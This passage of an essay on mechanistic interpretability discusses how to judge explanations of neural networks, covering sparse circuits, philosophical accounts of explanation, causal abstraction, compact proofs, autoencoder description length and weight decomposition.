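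The circuit for closing quotations has 12 nodes and nine edges. In the first layer, one neuron responds to either kind of quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a later layer, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the text. The model then produces the matching mark.

Gao and colleagues tested the circuits in two ways. When they froze every node outside a circuit at its average activation, the model could still do the task. When they instead removed the circuit's few nodes and left the rest intact, performance fell sharply. They acknowledge that freezing nodes at their averages imperfectly tests whether a circuit is faithful, and that full confidence would require a stricter method.

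For one task, their explanation also predicted mistakes nobody had seen. The task is to predict whether a Python list should end with one closing bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and a second head classifies the list as nested if the average is high. If the threshold is 0.15, two opening brackets in ten words or symbols give an average of 0.2 and the list is correctly classified as nested, but the same two brackets in 20 give 0.1, so the model would wrongly predict a single closing bracket.

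A long nested list should therefore make the model wrongly close only one bracket, and an extra opening bracket in a comment before a simple list should have the opposite effect. Both predictions were correct. The long-list attack even worked on dense models of similar ability. These results are much stronger evidence of understanding than a small circuit alone, because they show that someone could use the explanation to predict the effect of changing the input.

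Gao and colleagues studied three circuits by hand, and some were more separable than others. The researchers chose tasks that looked simple, then spent about a day on each circuit.

| Task | Edges connecting the main components to the rest of the model |
|---|---|
| Close a quotation | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Track whether a variable is a set or text | 100 |
| Count nested brackets | 283, plus 1,217 for minor components |

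They were optimistic that someone could trace the first circuit without examples of the task, but thought this would likely be difficult for the third. Even in a network with very few connections, a circuit that looks small in isolation may have a wide interface.

The experiments also show that a model can become easier to interpret even as its description gets longer. When Gao and colleagues made a model larger but kept the same number of nonzero weights, it became more capable and its circuits became simpler and easier to interpret. The larger model takes more bits to describe because each nonzero weight has more possible positions. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, recording the positions takes about 11.4 bits per nonzero weight, and doubling the total number of weights adds one more bit for each.

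However, sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match leading models, and had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Making a model of a given size sparser also makes it less capable. More complex tasks still involved concepts spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

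To learn about existing dense models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with small translation layers between them. They changed the sparse model's record of the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model, which became much more likely to produce the other mark. A similar experiment on a different task had a weaker effect. They call these results preliminary.

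The method seems to make small pieces of a network more meaningful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a person can interpret a substantial share of the nonzero weights one at a time, far more than in dense models. But it also reports that a single weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each.

### Separate modules that nobody understands

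Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability", and separability is also only a proxy. A network could consist of 100 unconnected networks like ARC's, each with 432 parameters and trained from a different random start. Each would receive its own list of ten numbers and output the position of the second-largest.

This network is as modular as a network can be, with a normalized cut of zero between its 100 parts. A description of it is also local, because a person can answer any question about the seventh list using only the seventh set of 432 weights, or 1,728 bytes out of 172,800. But they still couldn't say how most of those weights find the second-largest number, because nobody has fully explained even one network of this kind.

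Because the network is modular, they can predict that deleting the seventh module will leave the other 99 answers unchanged, and they can study each module separately. If all the modules had the same weights, an explanation of one would cover them all. If the weights differ, there are 100 modules to explain, and explaining one may provide only hints about the others.

Modules can be hard to understand even when the interface between them is narrow. Suppose one module sends its result to another as an eight-bit signal, but training has assigned the 256 possible signals to results in no apparent order. A person can see where the signal goes and cut the connection to test its effect, but to understand what the second module does with the signal, they would still have to work out what each value stands for.

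## Abstraction and shared concepts

If someone works out what each of the 256 signals stands for, they can describe the second module by what it does with that information and ignore most of its weights. This suggests another way to tell a useful short description from a ZIP file. Perhaps a short description explains something when it keeps only the details that make a difference and states them in terms the reader already understands.

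### A square peg and a round hole

Hilary Putnam's *Philosophy and our mental life* (1975) gives a well-known example. A board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch on each side. A rigid cubical peg, 15/16 of an inch on each side, goes through the square hole but not the round one. Each face measures about 1.33 inches (15/16 × √2) from corner to corner, which is too wide for the round hole.

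In principle, a physicist could deduce the same result from a list of every particle in the peg and the board. Putnam thought this would be a "terrible" explanation, if it was one at all, because it includes so much irrelevant detail. He also held that more general explanations are better, and the geometric one works for steel pegs as well as wooden ones.

Zipping the list of particles wouldn't improve the physicist's explanation, because the file would still record every particle. The geometric explanation is short because it leaves almost everything out, and nobody could rebuild the peg from it. What an explanation can leave out depends on the question. Someone asking whether the peg would float would need to know what it was made of.

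Elliott Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, objects that an explanation can contain more than the listener wants and still be an explanation. It would be wrong to say that the peg didn't fit the round hole because it was green, since the colour has no effect on the result, whereas the particles do. In the same way, a smoker may not want to hear which chemicals in smoke cause cancer, but those chemicals are still part of the explanation.

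In *Putnam on reductionism*, Lugg suggests that someone could accept every such deduction as an explanation but call only some of them revealing. On this view, a complete list of a network's weights might explain its outputs without being revealing. Interpretability researchers already have that list, so they are looking for something revealing, whatever they call it.

### Details that make no difference

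In *Depth*, Michael Strevens (2011) gives a procedure for deciding what to leave out of an explanation. He starts with everything that influenced an event, then removes or weakens each detail as far as possible while the rest still implies that the event happened, or at least makes it very likely. For example, the exact speed of a rock affects how a window shatters, but the window would have broken at many other speeds. The explanation only needs to include the fact that the rock was heavy and fast enough to break it.

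ARC did something similar with its 10-parameter network, which finds the smaller of two numbers. Where only one neuron is active, two inequalities could replace the exact values of *r* and *s*. Where both are active, the network is accurate only because two other quantities are almost equal, so the explanation has to include that near-equality.

Engineers also remove details that make little difference when they prune or quantize a network, but the result is still a list of weights. Frankle and Bau removed more than four-fifths of a network's weights without making its units easier to interpret. ARC's explanation is easier to follow partly because it describes the network in different terms, such as which neuron is active and which number is larger.

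Strevens doesn't allow every kind of weakening. "Either a rock or a sonic boom broke the window" is weaker than "a rock broke the window" and still implies that the window broke, but it combines two different processes. He therefore requires an explanation to be cohesive, which roughly means that the processes it covers must be similar in their fundamental physics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* reports complaints that this requirement is vague. The requirement also makes some useful explanations count as shallow, such as those in which biologists use the same equations for lions hunting zebras and spiders catching flies.

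Strevens also allows explanations to contain deliberate falsehoods, as long as they concern details that make no difference. The standard explanation of Boyle's law treats gas molecules as infinitely small, so that they never collide. ARC's rounded version of its 432-parameter network doesn't meet this condition, because ARC couldn't show that the rounding errors make no difference.

### What if things had been different?

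The philosopher James Woodward tests explanations by whether they answer "what-if-things-had-been-different questions". An explanation of the electric field around a long, straight wire should let someone work out how the field would change if the wire carried more charge or formed a loop. The wire's colour doesn't belong in the explanation because changing it wouldn't affect the field. Woodward's test is close to the test for understanding a network, which includes predicting what will happen if someone changes a part.

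An explanation can pass this test over a limited range. Hooke's law gives the force of a spring at different extensions, but fails when the spring stretches too far. An account of a network may likewise be right about small changes to an activation and wrong about large ones.

Laura Franklin-Hall and Brad Weslake object that Woodward's test always favours the most detailed description, because it can be used to answer the most questions. This is true of a neural network, since anyone with the weights and a computer can change any weight and see what happens. But they learn the answer by running the network, just as someone learns the digits of pi by running a program, and they may be no better at predicting what the next change will do.

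Woodward also notes that a few broad variables can sometimes make finer details irrelevant. In the rounded circuit from the 432-parameter network, the values of neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far. After the network reads 2 and 5, they hold 2 and 3. After it also reads 1, they hold 5 and 0. If the next number is 7, they change to 5 and 2 from either state. Someone who knows that the largest number so far is 5 can therefore predict what these two neurons will do next without knowing how it is divided between them.

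The division matters for neuron 6, which ignores the number just before the newest one and so needs the record from before that number arrived. A description that mentions only the record leaves out something essential about neuron 6, though nothing important about neurons 2 and 4.

### Four decimals or one angle

The rotation matrix from the discussion of ZIP files is a simple case in which new terms make a description both shorter and more useful. A rotation by an angle θ has the matrix

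| | |
|---|---|
| cos θ | −sin θ |
| sin θ | cos θ |

For the matrix in that discussion, θ is 54 degrees.

A reader who knows about rotations can use the angle to work out what happens when the matrix is applied repeatedly. Applying it twice turns the plane by 108 degrees. Applying it 20 times turns the plane by 1,080 degrees, or exactly three full turns, so every point ends up where it started. Someone who had only the four decimals could reach the same conclusion by multiplying matrices, but probably wouldn't see why it was true.

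The angle is much less useful to someone who has never learned about rotations. They would also need the formula above and a way to calculate sines and cosines, which would take far more space than the four decimals. The angle works as a short description because most readers learned this trigonometry at school.

The angle is also useful for predicting the effects of only some changes to the matrix. An engineer can easily see what would happen if the angle were 60 degrees instead of 54. But if the engineer set only the top left entry to zero, the matrix would no longer be a rotation, and no angle would describe it. The engineer would have to go back to the four entries.

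The mistaken answer of 36 degrees, from the replies to *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, is as short and familiar as the correct one. Someone who believed it would expect ten applications of the matrix to return every point to its starting position, but they turn the plane by 540 degrees, so every point ends up on the opposite side of the centre. A reader can catch the mistake only by comparing the description with the matrix.

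### Matching a network to an algorithm

Causal abstraction applies the same comparison to networks. A researcher proposes a simple algorithm with a few variables, then specifies which activations correspond to each variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding activations in the network.

For neurons 2 and 4 in the rounded circuit, the algorithm could have one variable, the record *R*, which starts at zero and changes according to the rule

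*R* ← max(*R*, new number).

The mapping is *R* = neuron 2 + neuron 4. It works during an ordinary run because the circuit's rules make the new sum

(neuron 2 + neuron 4) + ReLU(new number − neuron 2 − neuron 4),

which is the larger of the old sum and the new number.

A researcher can test the mapping further with an interchange intervention, which copies activations from one run of the network into another. Suppose the network has read 2 and 5 in the first run, so the record is 5. In a second run, it has read 9 and 3, and neurons 2 and 4 hold 9 and 0. The researcher copies these two values into the same neurons in the first run, then lets the network read 1 and 4. Under the algorithm, the final record should now be 9 instead of 5. The two neurons in the circuit stay at 9 and 0, so this prediction is correct.

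In larger networks, a variable is usually spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore use a reversible function, called an alignment map, to convert a layer's activations into new coordinates. They swap the coordinates that are supposed to represent the variable, then convert the result back into activations. The map is usually linear. For a layer with two neurons, it could be the 54-degree rotation.

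Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed a method in which a computer learns the map by adjusting it until the network's answers after many swaps match the algorithm's. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of new swaps after which the answers still match.

### When any algorithm will fit

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be as complicated as the researcher likes. They proved that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that does the task, given some further assumptions:

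- It must be possible to list the inputs one by one, as it is for texts and digital images.
- Every layer must keep enough information to identify the input.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations must lead to each possible output.
- The network must have room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.

The proof covers only swaps that use values the network and the algorithm can produce from real inputs. Sutter and colleagues consider its assumptions reasonable but acknowledge that some networks violate them.

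Roughly, the theorem holds because the map can carry out the algorithm's computation itself. Each layer keeps enough information to identify the input, so a sufficiently complicated map can use that information to calculate any variable the algorithm uses. When the map converts the coordinates back, it can produce activations that make the later layers give the required answer. The match then shows what the map can calculate, and may show nothing about how the network normally reaches its answers.

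This also happened in experiments. In one, a small network received four items and had to output whether the statements "the first two match" and "the last two match" were either both true or both false. With linear maps, two plausible algorithms fitted the third layer much less well than the earlier layers, which seemed to show where the network stored the results of its comparisons. With nonlinear maps, both algorithms fitted almost perfectly in every layer, so the fit no longer suggested a location. The most complicated map scored over 80% even on a network with random weights.

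A third algorithm, which copies the first item and works out the answer later, scored around 50% with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their nonlinear maps were too small to match it, since the network seems to keep the first item's identity. So a perfect map may exist in theory, but a computer may not be able to find it.

They also tested Pythia language models on prompts such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one variable, which records whether the second sentence starts with the first or the second name. Only the models with 160 million and 410 million parameters learned the task, but with a nonlinear map, the algorithm perfectly fitted random-weight versions of every model. A model with random weights can't do the task, so the algorithm can't explain how the model does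 it.

The linear map gave more sensible results, as its score rose roughly in line with the 410-million-parameter model's accuracy during training. The most complicated map scored almost perfectly from the start, although the model only began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps.

One way to avoid meaningless matches is to allow only linear maps, but this assumes that networks store information linearly, which researchers dispute. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) notes that some neuroscientists think linear mappings between brains and models are too permissive, while others think they may be too restrictive. It reports no known case of a causal variable with a nonlinear representation in a pretrained large language model, but cites small recurrent networks that do store sequences nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues see strong evidence for nonlinear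 storage, though part of that evidence is a result about multidimensional features, which the first paper counts as linear.

Another solution is to count the map as part of the description. For a layer of 16 neurons, a linear map of the kind Sutter and colleagues used has 120 adjustable numbers, while the algorithm for comparing the four items fits on one line. A researcher who reports only the algorithm leaves out most of the description, as does someone who describes a network in a programming language that has a special command for it.

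Researchers who count the map's complexity must still decide how much more of it to accept for a better match. Sutter and colleagues say there is no principled way to decide. Researchers had the same argument about probes, which are small models trained to read information from a network's activations, and never settled it. They can at least report the map's size alongside its score and run the same method on a network with random weights. If the random network scores just as well, the match is poor evidence about the trained one.

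### Clear but wrong

A description can be simple and readable but match the network well only on familiar data. In 2023, Dan Friedman and colleagues trained small language models on tasks such as matching brackets, then simplified the models' internal representations. The simplified versions closely matched the originals on data similar to the training data, but less closely on data designed to test generalisation. Someone who studied only a simplified version could therefore have misjudged how the original would handle new cases.

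Sutter and colleagues found a similar problem two years later. Their alignment map for the sentences about Juana and Kristi scored low on names it had not seen in training. The map had apparently learned something about particular names instead of a general way to find the variable. Anyone who saw only the results for familiar names would still have thought that "the model checks which name comes first" sounded like a good explanation.

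*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* takes this problem into account by defining faithfulness for a stated range of data. An explanation of how a network handles lists of numbers can therefore be faithful for short lists but wrong for long ones.

It helps to test an explanation's surprising predictions. Gao and colleagues did this when they used their account of bracket counting to predict a small model's mistakes. A summary that only described the model's usual success would not have predicted those mistakes.

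### Whose concepts?

People can describe the same network accurately in many different terms. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) argue in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that there is no single correct way to divide a network into parts. Biologists likewise study cells, organs and ecosystems, and none of these is the one true level of explanation. The best level for controlling a network's outputs may differ from the best level for detecting whether it is deceptive.

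At any of these levels, a network may use concepts that people have no words for. John Hewitt, Robert Geirhos and Been Kim argued in 2025 that people can't fully understand AI with their existing vocabulary. They proposed inventing words for machine concepts that people need to learn and for human concepts that people want to teach to machines. A good new word would be general enough to use in many situations but specific enough to be informative.

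Researchers taught a language model new words that made its answers longer or more varied. This shows that a model can learn a word for something people already understand, but it is much weaker evidence that people can learn words for what a model has discovered. The grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's chess concepts are a better example of people learning from a machine, though they learned from positions and moves rather than definitions.

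Naming something isn't enough to make it understandable. Williams and colleagues point out that researchers use the word "feature" both for something inside a network, such as a direction in its activations, and for what it represents, such as a curve in an image. A researcher can give the direction a new name without knowing what it represents. The name would make reports about the network shorter, but readers would learn no more from it than from "feature 407".

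A new word also takes up space because it needs a definition. Suppose a concept takes 100 bits to describe in ordinary language, while a new word for it takes 20 bits and its definition takes 400. Each use of the word saves 80 bits, so it takes five uses to offset the definition. The new concepts in the experiment with aliens probably appeared too rarely to justify the effort of learning them. A word for something that appears in thousands of networks would be worth much more effort.

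If shared concepts are part of what makes a description explanatory, the same description can be an explanation for one reader and not for another. Intelligibility then depends on the reader, but it isn't a matter of opinion, because a researcher can test it by giving someone the description, changing part of the network and checking whether they predict the result. A reader can feel sure that they understand the 36-degree rotation and still be wrong about the result of applying it ten times.

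A more serious problem is that a reader could know so much that the description hardly matters. For someone who has studied one network for ten years and can predict the effect of changing almost any weight, a printout of the weights might work as an explanation. Anyone else would first have to learn what the expert knows, so a fair estimate of the explanation's length would have to include that knowledge.

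## Measures of length meant to track understanding

An explanation's length also depends on what it is supposed to shorten. *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* questions the usual talk of a trade-off between the completeness and length of an explanation of a network. Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, compares his confusion about GPT-4 to that of a 17th-century scholar looking at a Toyota Corolla. The scholar needs the principle of the combustion engine, not a blueprint of every plate and cable, however compact. For language models, Bushnaq wants a sketch of Python code that he could write himself and that could talk without any training.

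One commenter doubted that such a sketch exists and guessed that anything close to it would be disappointing, while an illuminating account might be tremendously complex. Others suggested starting with the TinyStories models, small networks that write children's stories. The one-layer version has 21 million parameters, or 42 megabytes at 16 bits each. Someone guessed that a model of this size rewritten as ordinary code would take up tens to hundreds of megabytes, so the code could easily be longer than the weights.

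In another reply, a researcher who co-wrote a paper on formal proofs about networks objects that the length of the blueprint, which corresponds to the weights, is the wrong length to consider. Like Sharkey, this researcher thinks an explanation should shorten the record of what the network does on each input, in this case every piece of its training text. If the scholar already knew about sparks and burning fuel, a frame-by-frame record of a moving Corolla would eventually convince him that such a car can move, but he would still have trouble holding the whole record in his head.

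This gives another answer to the ZIP puzzle. Zipping the weights shortens the blueprint, but finding out what the network does on a million inputs still takes a million runs. Someone who knew the mechanism could skip most of them.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measured this saving in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They proved that small networks were right on at least a certain share of inputs, and used the length of each proof to measure how much the explanation it relied on compressed the network's behaviour.

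Jason Gross described the method in an interview with Filan (2025), *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*. Each proof has a program that calculates a lower bound on accuracy from the weights, and a mathematical argument that the bound is valid for any weights. The length of the proof is essentially the program's running time.

Someone who understands nothing about a network can still prove its exact accuracy by running it on every input. If they run it on only half the inputs, the highest accuracy they can guarantee is 50%, since the network might be wrong on all the others. Proving that the accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. An explanation has to guarantee a higher accuracy than running the network would for the same amount of work.

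The networks were about the simplest possible transformers, the type of network behind language models. Each had one layer with one attention head, and had to output the largest number in a sequence. If the numbers run from 0 to 63, there are about 17 million sequences of four numbers, which a computer can check quickly, but more than 10³⁶ sequences of 20.

Gross first sets a budget, such as the cube of the number of possible values. He can then sort the sequences into cases by their last number, their largest number and their next largest number. With 64 values, this makes at most 262,144 cases, however long the sequences are. For example, the case with 10 as the last number, 50 as the largest and 30 as the next largest contains 186 sequences of four numbers and about 8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 20.

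A single calculation can cover the whole case if it assumes the worst about everything else. Suppose the attention head gives larger numbers more weight and copies the numbers it attends to. If the network would still output 50 when the other numbers interfere as much as possible, it is right on every sequence in the case. If the calculation can't rule out another output, the researchers have to count every sequence in the case as a possible error. A wrong idea of the mechanism therefore tends to produce a poor bound.

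Gross and colleagues tried 102 proof strategies on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require and provide more understanding of the mechanism, and more faithful explanations gave tighter bounds. Gross told Filan that finding proofs of a reasonable size requires understanding. However, the task was very simple, and the researchers didn't test whether the short proofs helped anyone else understand the networks.

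A short proof may not always reflect understanding, because a proof's length includes the time needed to check it but not the time needed to find it. A proof can therefore contain a complicated string of numbers that a computer found by a long search, and a reader could confirm that the numbers work without learning why. Gross is partly interested in proofs as a target for automated research. OpenAI once used a language model to label another model's neurons, and it was hard to know how far to trust the labels. Requiring a system to produce short proofs of tight bounds would make cheating harder.

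The main obstacle is noise, meaning the many small numbers in a trained network that do nothing useful and roughly cancel out. Suppose 10,000 of them each add or subtract 0.01. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 1 in either direction. But a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which all the signs agree and the total is 100. Researchers can rule this out by adding up the actual numbers, but the proof was meant to avoid that kind of work.

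Other noise comes from parts of the network that matter for some inputs but not for the ones in question. Random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so they interfere very little. Confirming this for 10,000 directions means comparing about 50 million pairs, and Gross knows of no method that takes much less computation unless someone chooses the directions systematically. He advises projects that retrain networks to suppress noise. Retraining could shorten proofs, but they would be about the retrained networks rather than the originals. Noise is less of a problem for ARC's surprise accounting, because the explanations it scores don't have to guarantee anything about the worst case.

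### Counting bits in a dictionary of features

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, applied description length to sparse autoencoders. They imagine someone sending a network's activations to a friend. The sender transmits a list of active features and their strengths, along with a dictionary that turns the list back into activations. For each input, the list takes at most about

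L₀(B + log₂ D) bits,

where L₀ is the number of active features, B is the number of bits for each strength, and D is the number of features in the dictionary. Identifying one feature among D takes log₂ D bits. The table applies the formula to GPT-2, with seven bits for each strength.

| What the sender transmits | Active entries | Size of dictionary | Bits per input word or symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
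| The 768 activations themselves | 768 | None | 5,376 |
| Features from an ordinary autoencoder | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| One entry for each possible text of 128 words or symbols | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | 2,006 |

The paper prints 13,993 bits for the last row, apparently because it multiplies by the seven bits instead of adding them. The autoencoder still has the shortest list, although it only approximates the activations.

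Autoencoder training usually rewards sparsity, meaning a low L₀. With fewer active features, an autoencoder generally needs a larger dictionary to stay equally accurate. In the extreme case, shown in the last row of the table, each dictionary entry stands for one whole text, so the list is as sparse as possible but the dictionary is just a catalogue of examples.

The formula alone doesn't fully prevent this, because a dictionary only needs entries for texts that occur in the data. With a billion entries, log₂ D is about 30, and the list takes only 37 bits per input. The dictionary is much larger, at 5,376 bits for each of the billion entries. Ayonrinde and colleagues include the dictionary in their definition of description length, but they treat it as negligible for large datasets. That is reasonable only if the dictionary stops growing as the dataset grows.

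Sparsity can also lead autoencoders to split features unnecessarily. Suppose features A and B are each present on 10% of inputs. An autoencoder could add a third feature for A and B together and keep the original two for when A or B appears alone. The table shows the effect, using an ideal code for each feature.

| Inputs with both A and B | Average active features, without and with the third | Average bits, without and with the third |
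|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.20 and 0.19 | 0.94 and 0.95 |
| 8% | 0.20 and 0.12 | 0.94 and 0.69 |

The extra feature makes the list sparser in both rows, but it saves bits only in the second, where A and B usually occur together and treating the pair as one thing makes more sense.

In an experiment on images of handwritten digits, Ayonrinde and colleagues compared autoencoders that were equally accurate. Those with many active features had learned small fragments of digits, and those with very few had learned something close to whole digits. The shortest description came from an autoencoder whose features looked like pen strokes that several digits share. The result is encouraging, but it depends on the researchers' own interpretation of the pictures.

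They don't think a short description is enough, however. They also require independent additivity, which means that the explanation of several features together should be roughly the sum of their separate explanations:

e(z₁ + z₂ + …) ≈ e(z₁) + e(z₂) + …

Someone who understands "blue" and "ball" can understand "blue ball" without studying the combination. If features didn't combine this way, a reader with a dictionary of 25,000 features might have to study more than 312 million pairs, as well as larger groups.

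An ordinary autoencoder treats features separately when it rebuilds activations, because it adds up one vector for each active feature. But the rest of the network may not treat them separately. For example, a later layer might respond to "not" and "good" together in a way that its responses to each word alone don't explain. Gross ran into this problem when he tried to turn a related type of autoencoder into proofs. He had to bound how the autoencoder's errors affect the network's output, and doing this separately for every input would save nothing. The method works only if researchers can run the features through the network one at a time and then combine the results.

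Bushnaq estimated that replacing a language model's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually makes it perform like a model trained with less than a tenth or even a hundredth of the computation. At the time, the best autoencoder he knew of was OpenAI's for GPT-4, which had 16 million features. A common score, "loss recovered", can make the damage look small. Suppose a model's loss is 2, rises to 3 with the autoencoder and would rise to 13 with the activations erased. The score is then 1 − 1/11, or about 91%. If the part of the activations that the autoencoder misses contains much of the model's ability, a short description of the rest leaves much of that ability unexplained.

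### Dividing up the weights

A list of active features doesn't show how the weights produced them. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, therefore decompose the weights themselves. Their method is called adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, and several of them work at the interpretability company Goodfire. It writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces,

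W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how strongly the incoming activations point along one direction, *v*, and writes the result along another, *u*. In a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, a piece takes 2,000 numbers to specify instead of a million. The method can use more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns, which lets it handle superposition.

Training encourages the pieces, or groups of them, to meet four requirements:

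- They add up to the network's original weights.
- As few of them as possible matter for the output on any one input.
- The ones that matter are enough to produce that output, whichever of the others remain.
- Each is as simple as possible.

Deleting all the remaining pieces together is not enough to test the requirement about them. Suppose that, on some input, one piece adds 5 to a score and another subtracts 5. Deleting both leaves the score unchanged, so a researcher might conclude that neither matters, but deleting only one changes the score by 5. To rule out such cases, the researcher has to consider every combination of deletions, and 100 supposedly unnecessary pieces have 2¹⁰⁰ combinations.

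The first method in this family was attribution-based parameter decomposition, from the 2025 paper by Mendel, Sharkey and others on mechanistic description length. Its components were as large as the whole network, so running it took a lot of compute. Its successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, used smaller components and tested random combinations of deletions. VPD searches for the deletions that do the most damage and trains the components to withstand them.

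Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters and compared VPD with transcoders, which imitate a network's layers using sparse features. They found VPD's pieces about as interpretable as the transcoders' features, with less unnecessary splitting and a better balance between sparsity and accuracy. They also found pieces of attention behaviour that were spread across several heads. For example, two pieces together detect "it" with a verb such as "is". They used the pieces to trace how the model chooses gendered possessive pronouns and closes brackets.

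They also rewrote by hand the part of the weights involved in predicting emotions, and report that the model changed predictably. They present this as a proof of concept, and it covers one behaviour in a small model. Still, it is more convincing than a short description alone, because rebuilding a part to do a stated job is among the hardest tests of an explanation.

Bushnaq and colleagues assume that a typical network is modular, meaning that it doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input. They also ask, in a section heading, what kind of description should be short. VPD favours inputs that need few, simple pieces of the weights, but the computation those pieces perform together may still be complicated.

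A single unit is enough to show the difference. Suppose one piece contributes *a*, another contributes *b*, and the unit computes

ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1).

If *a* and *b* are both 0.6, the output is 0.2. If one is 0.6 and the other is zero, the output is zero. The unit therefore detects the two together, and a reader can't learn this from separate descriptions of the pieces. According to Gross, nonlinear steps like this seem to be the hardest parts of a network to compress. The number of pieces in use is a reasonable stand-in for the length of the computation, but a computation that uses few pieces isn't necessarily simple. Bushnaq and colleagues present their pieces as a basis for further analysis.

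### Building intelligibility into the code

Gauderis and colleagues treat many interpretability methods as forms of "compressive refinement". A researcher divides the network into new parts that together reproduce the original's behavior to a stated accuracy and take fewer bits to describe than the original.

One of their examples is a network that identifies an animal and its colour. With ten animals and ten colours, a single part that handles every combination separately needs 100 entries, while separate parts for animals and colours need 20 in total. At eight bits an entry, the description shrinks from 800 bits to 160, plus the bits needed to describe how the parts connect.

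A shorter description of this kind can still be harder to understand. Gauderis and colleagues therefore divide the length of an explanation into two terms:

L = L_rep + L_int.

L_rep is the number of bits needed to describe the parts and their connections. L_int is the number needed to relate the parts to concepts the reader understands. Under the parsimony criterion, a refinement must reduce L_rep by at least as much as it increases L_int. A refinement that reduces L_rep by 500 bits but increases L_int by 600 fails this criterion because it makes the explanation 100 bits longer.

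Researchers can calculate L_rep once they have chosen a code, but nobody knows how to calculate L_int for a human reader. Gauderis and colleagues try to connect the two through the choice of code. Any code gives some structures shorter descriptions than others, so they propose one that favours structures people are likely to understand, such as sparse or hierarchical ones. They prove that every compressive refinement satisfies the parsimony criterion if the code never gives a shorter description to something harder to interpret.

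This proof assumes what a reader would most want it to establish, that a shorter description never goes with a less intelligible structure. It follows immediately that shortening the description can't make the structure less intelligible. To design a code with this property, someone would first have to find out which structures people understand best. Plausible guesses about this can be wrong, as when named concepts slowed readers down in the experiment with aliens.

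Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They also argue that if a suitable code doesn't allow a shorter description, this indicates that the network's parts have no simpler interpretation. But researchers could draw that conclusion only if they already knew that the code matched people's abilities. Gauderis and colleagues add that standard measures of complexity assume unlimited computing power, so they model human readers poorly.

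Dividing a network into simpler parts can also produce an enormous number of connections. To address this, Gauderis and colleagues rely on a result that any function a computer can calculate efficiently can be built from a manageable number of parts, each with only a few inputs. That may keep the diagram from growing exponentially, but it doesn't make the diagram readable. A compiled program also consists of simple operations with few inputs, and it is still hard to read.

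The hope behind the proposed code is called explanatory optimism. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* sets out its general form, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that allow neural networks to generalise. Gauderis and colleagues use a weaker version, limited to most of the important behaviour and to explanations up to some level of complexity. The intuition is that the regularities a network uses to solve a task often match the concepts people use to understand it.

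Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that mechanistic interpretability can't succeed unless the conjecture is true. Their argument makes the conjecture important but isn't evidence for it. The grandmasters' improvement after studying AlphaZero offers some support. Failures are harder to interpret. For example, ARC's unexplained 432-parameter network might have a clear explanation that nobody has found.

### Training for simple weights

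*Generating Interpretable Networks Using Hypernetworks* (Liao, Liu and Tegmark, 2023), a forerunner of these measures, gave a more direct test on a small task. It used one network, a hypernetwork, to generate the weights of another. Training rewarded the hypernetwork for making the second network accurate and penalized it for the information it used to specify the weights. A setting called β controlled the balance between accuracy and information.

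The generated networks had 16 inputs and 48 hidden neurons, and had to add up the absolute values of 16 numbers. Liao and colleagues found three main methods among them. The one they had expected uses two neurons for each input, based on

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

Another, which they named the pudding algorithm, is based on

|*x*₁| + |*x*₂| + … = 2(ReLU(*x*₁) + ReLU(*x*₂) + …) − (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + …).

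For the inputs 3 and −2, this gives 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. It can work with 17 neurons instead of 32, because a single neuron can compute the last sum for all the inputs. The remaining method, the convexity algorithm, only approximates the answer, by adding up the outputs of neurons that respond in random directions.

Liao and colleagues had not expected the pudding or convexity algorithms, but they could understand both afterwards. A network of the same size, trained in the ordinary way, was more accurate, but they could only hypothesize about how it worked. On this task, rewarding simplicity made networks easier for the researchers to interpret.

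Increasing β, and with it the pressure toward simplicity, didn't always help. At high values, the hypernetwork often still produced the convexity algorithm, because it can generate random directions easily. Similarly, the random seed in Li, Farkhoor and colleagues' method supplied millions of weights while adding almost nothing to the description's length. The resulting network was simple by this measure, but it computed the sum less accurately than the methods that handle each input separately.

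The table compares the measures.

| Measure | What gets shorter | What else it requires | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proofs | The work needed to check a bound on accuracy | A tight bound that holds in the worst case | That large, noisy networks have short proofs, and that people could follow them |
| Description length for autoencoders | The list of active features and the dictionary | Accurate reconstruction, and features that people can understand separately | That the rest of the network treats the features separately |
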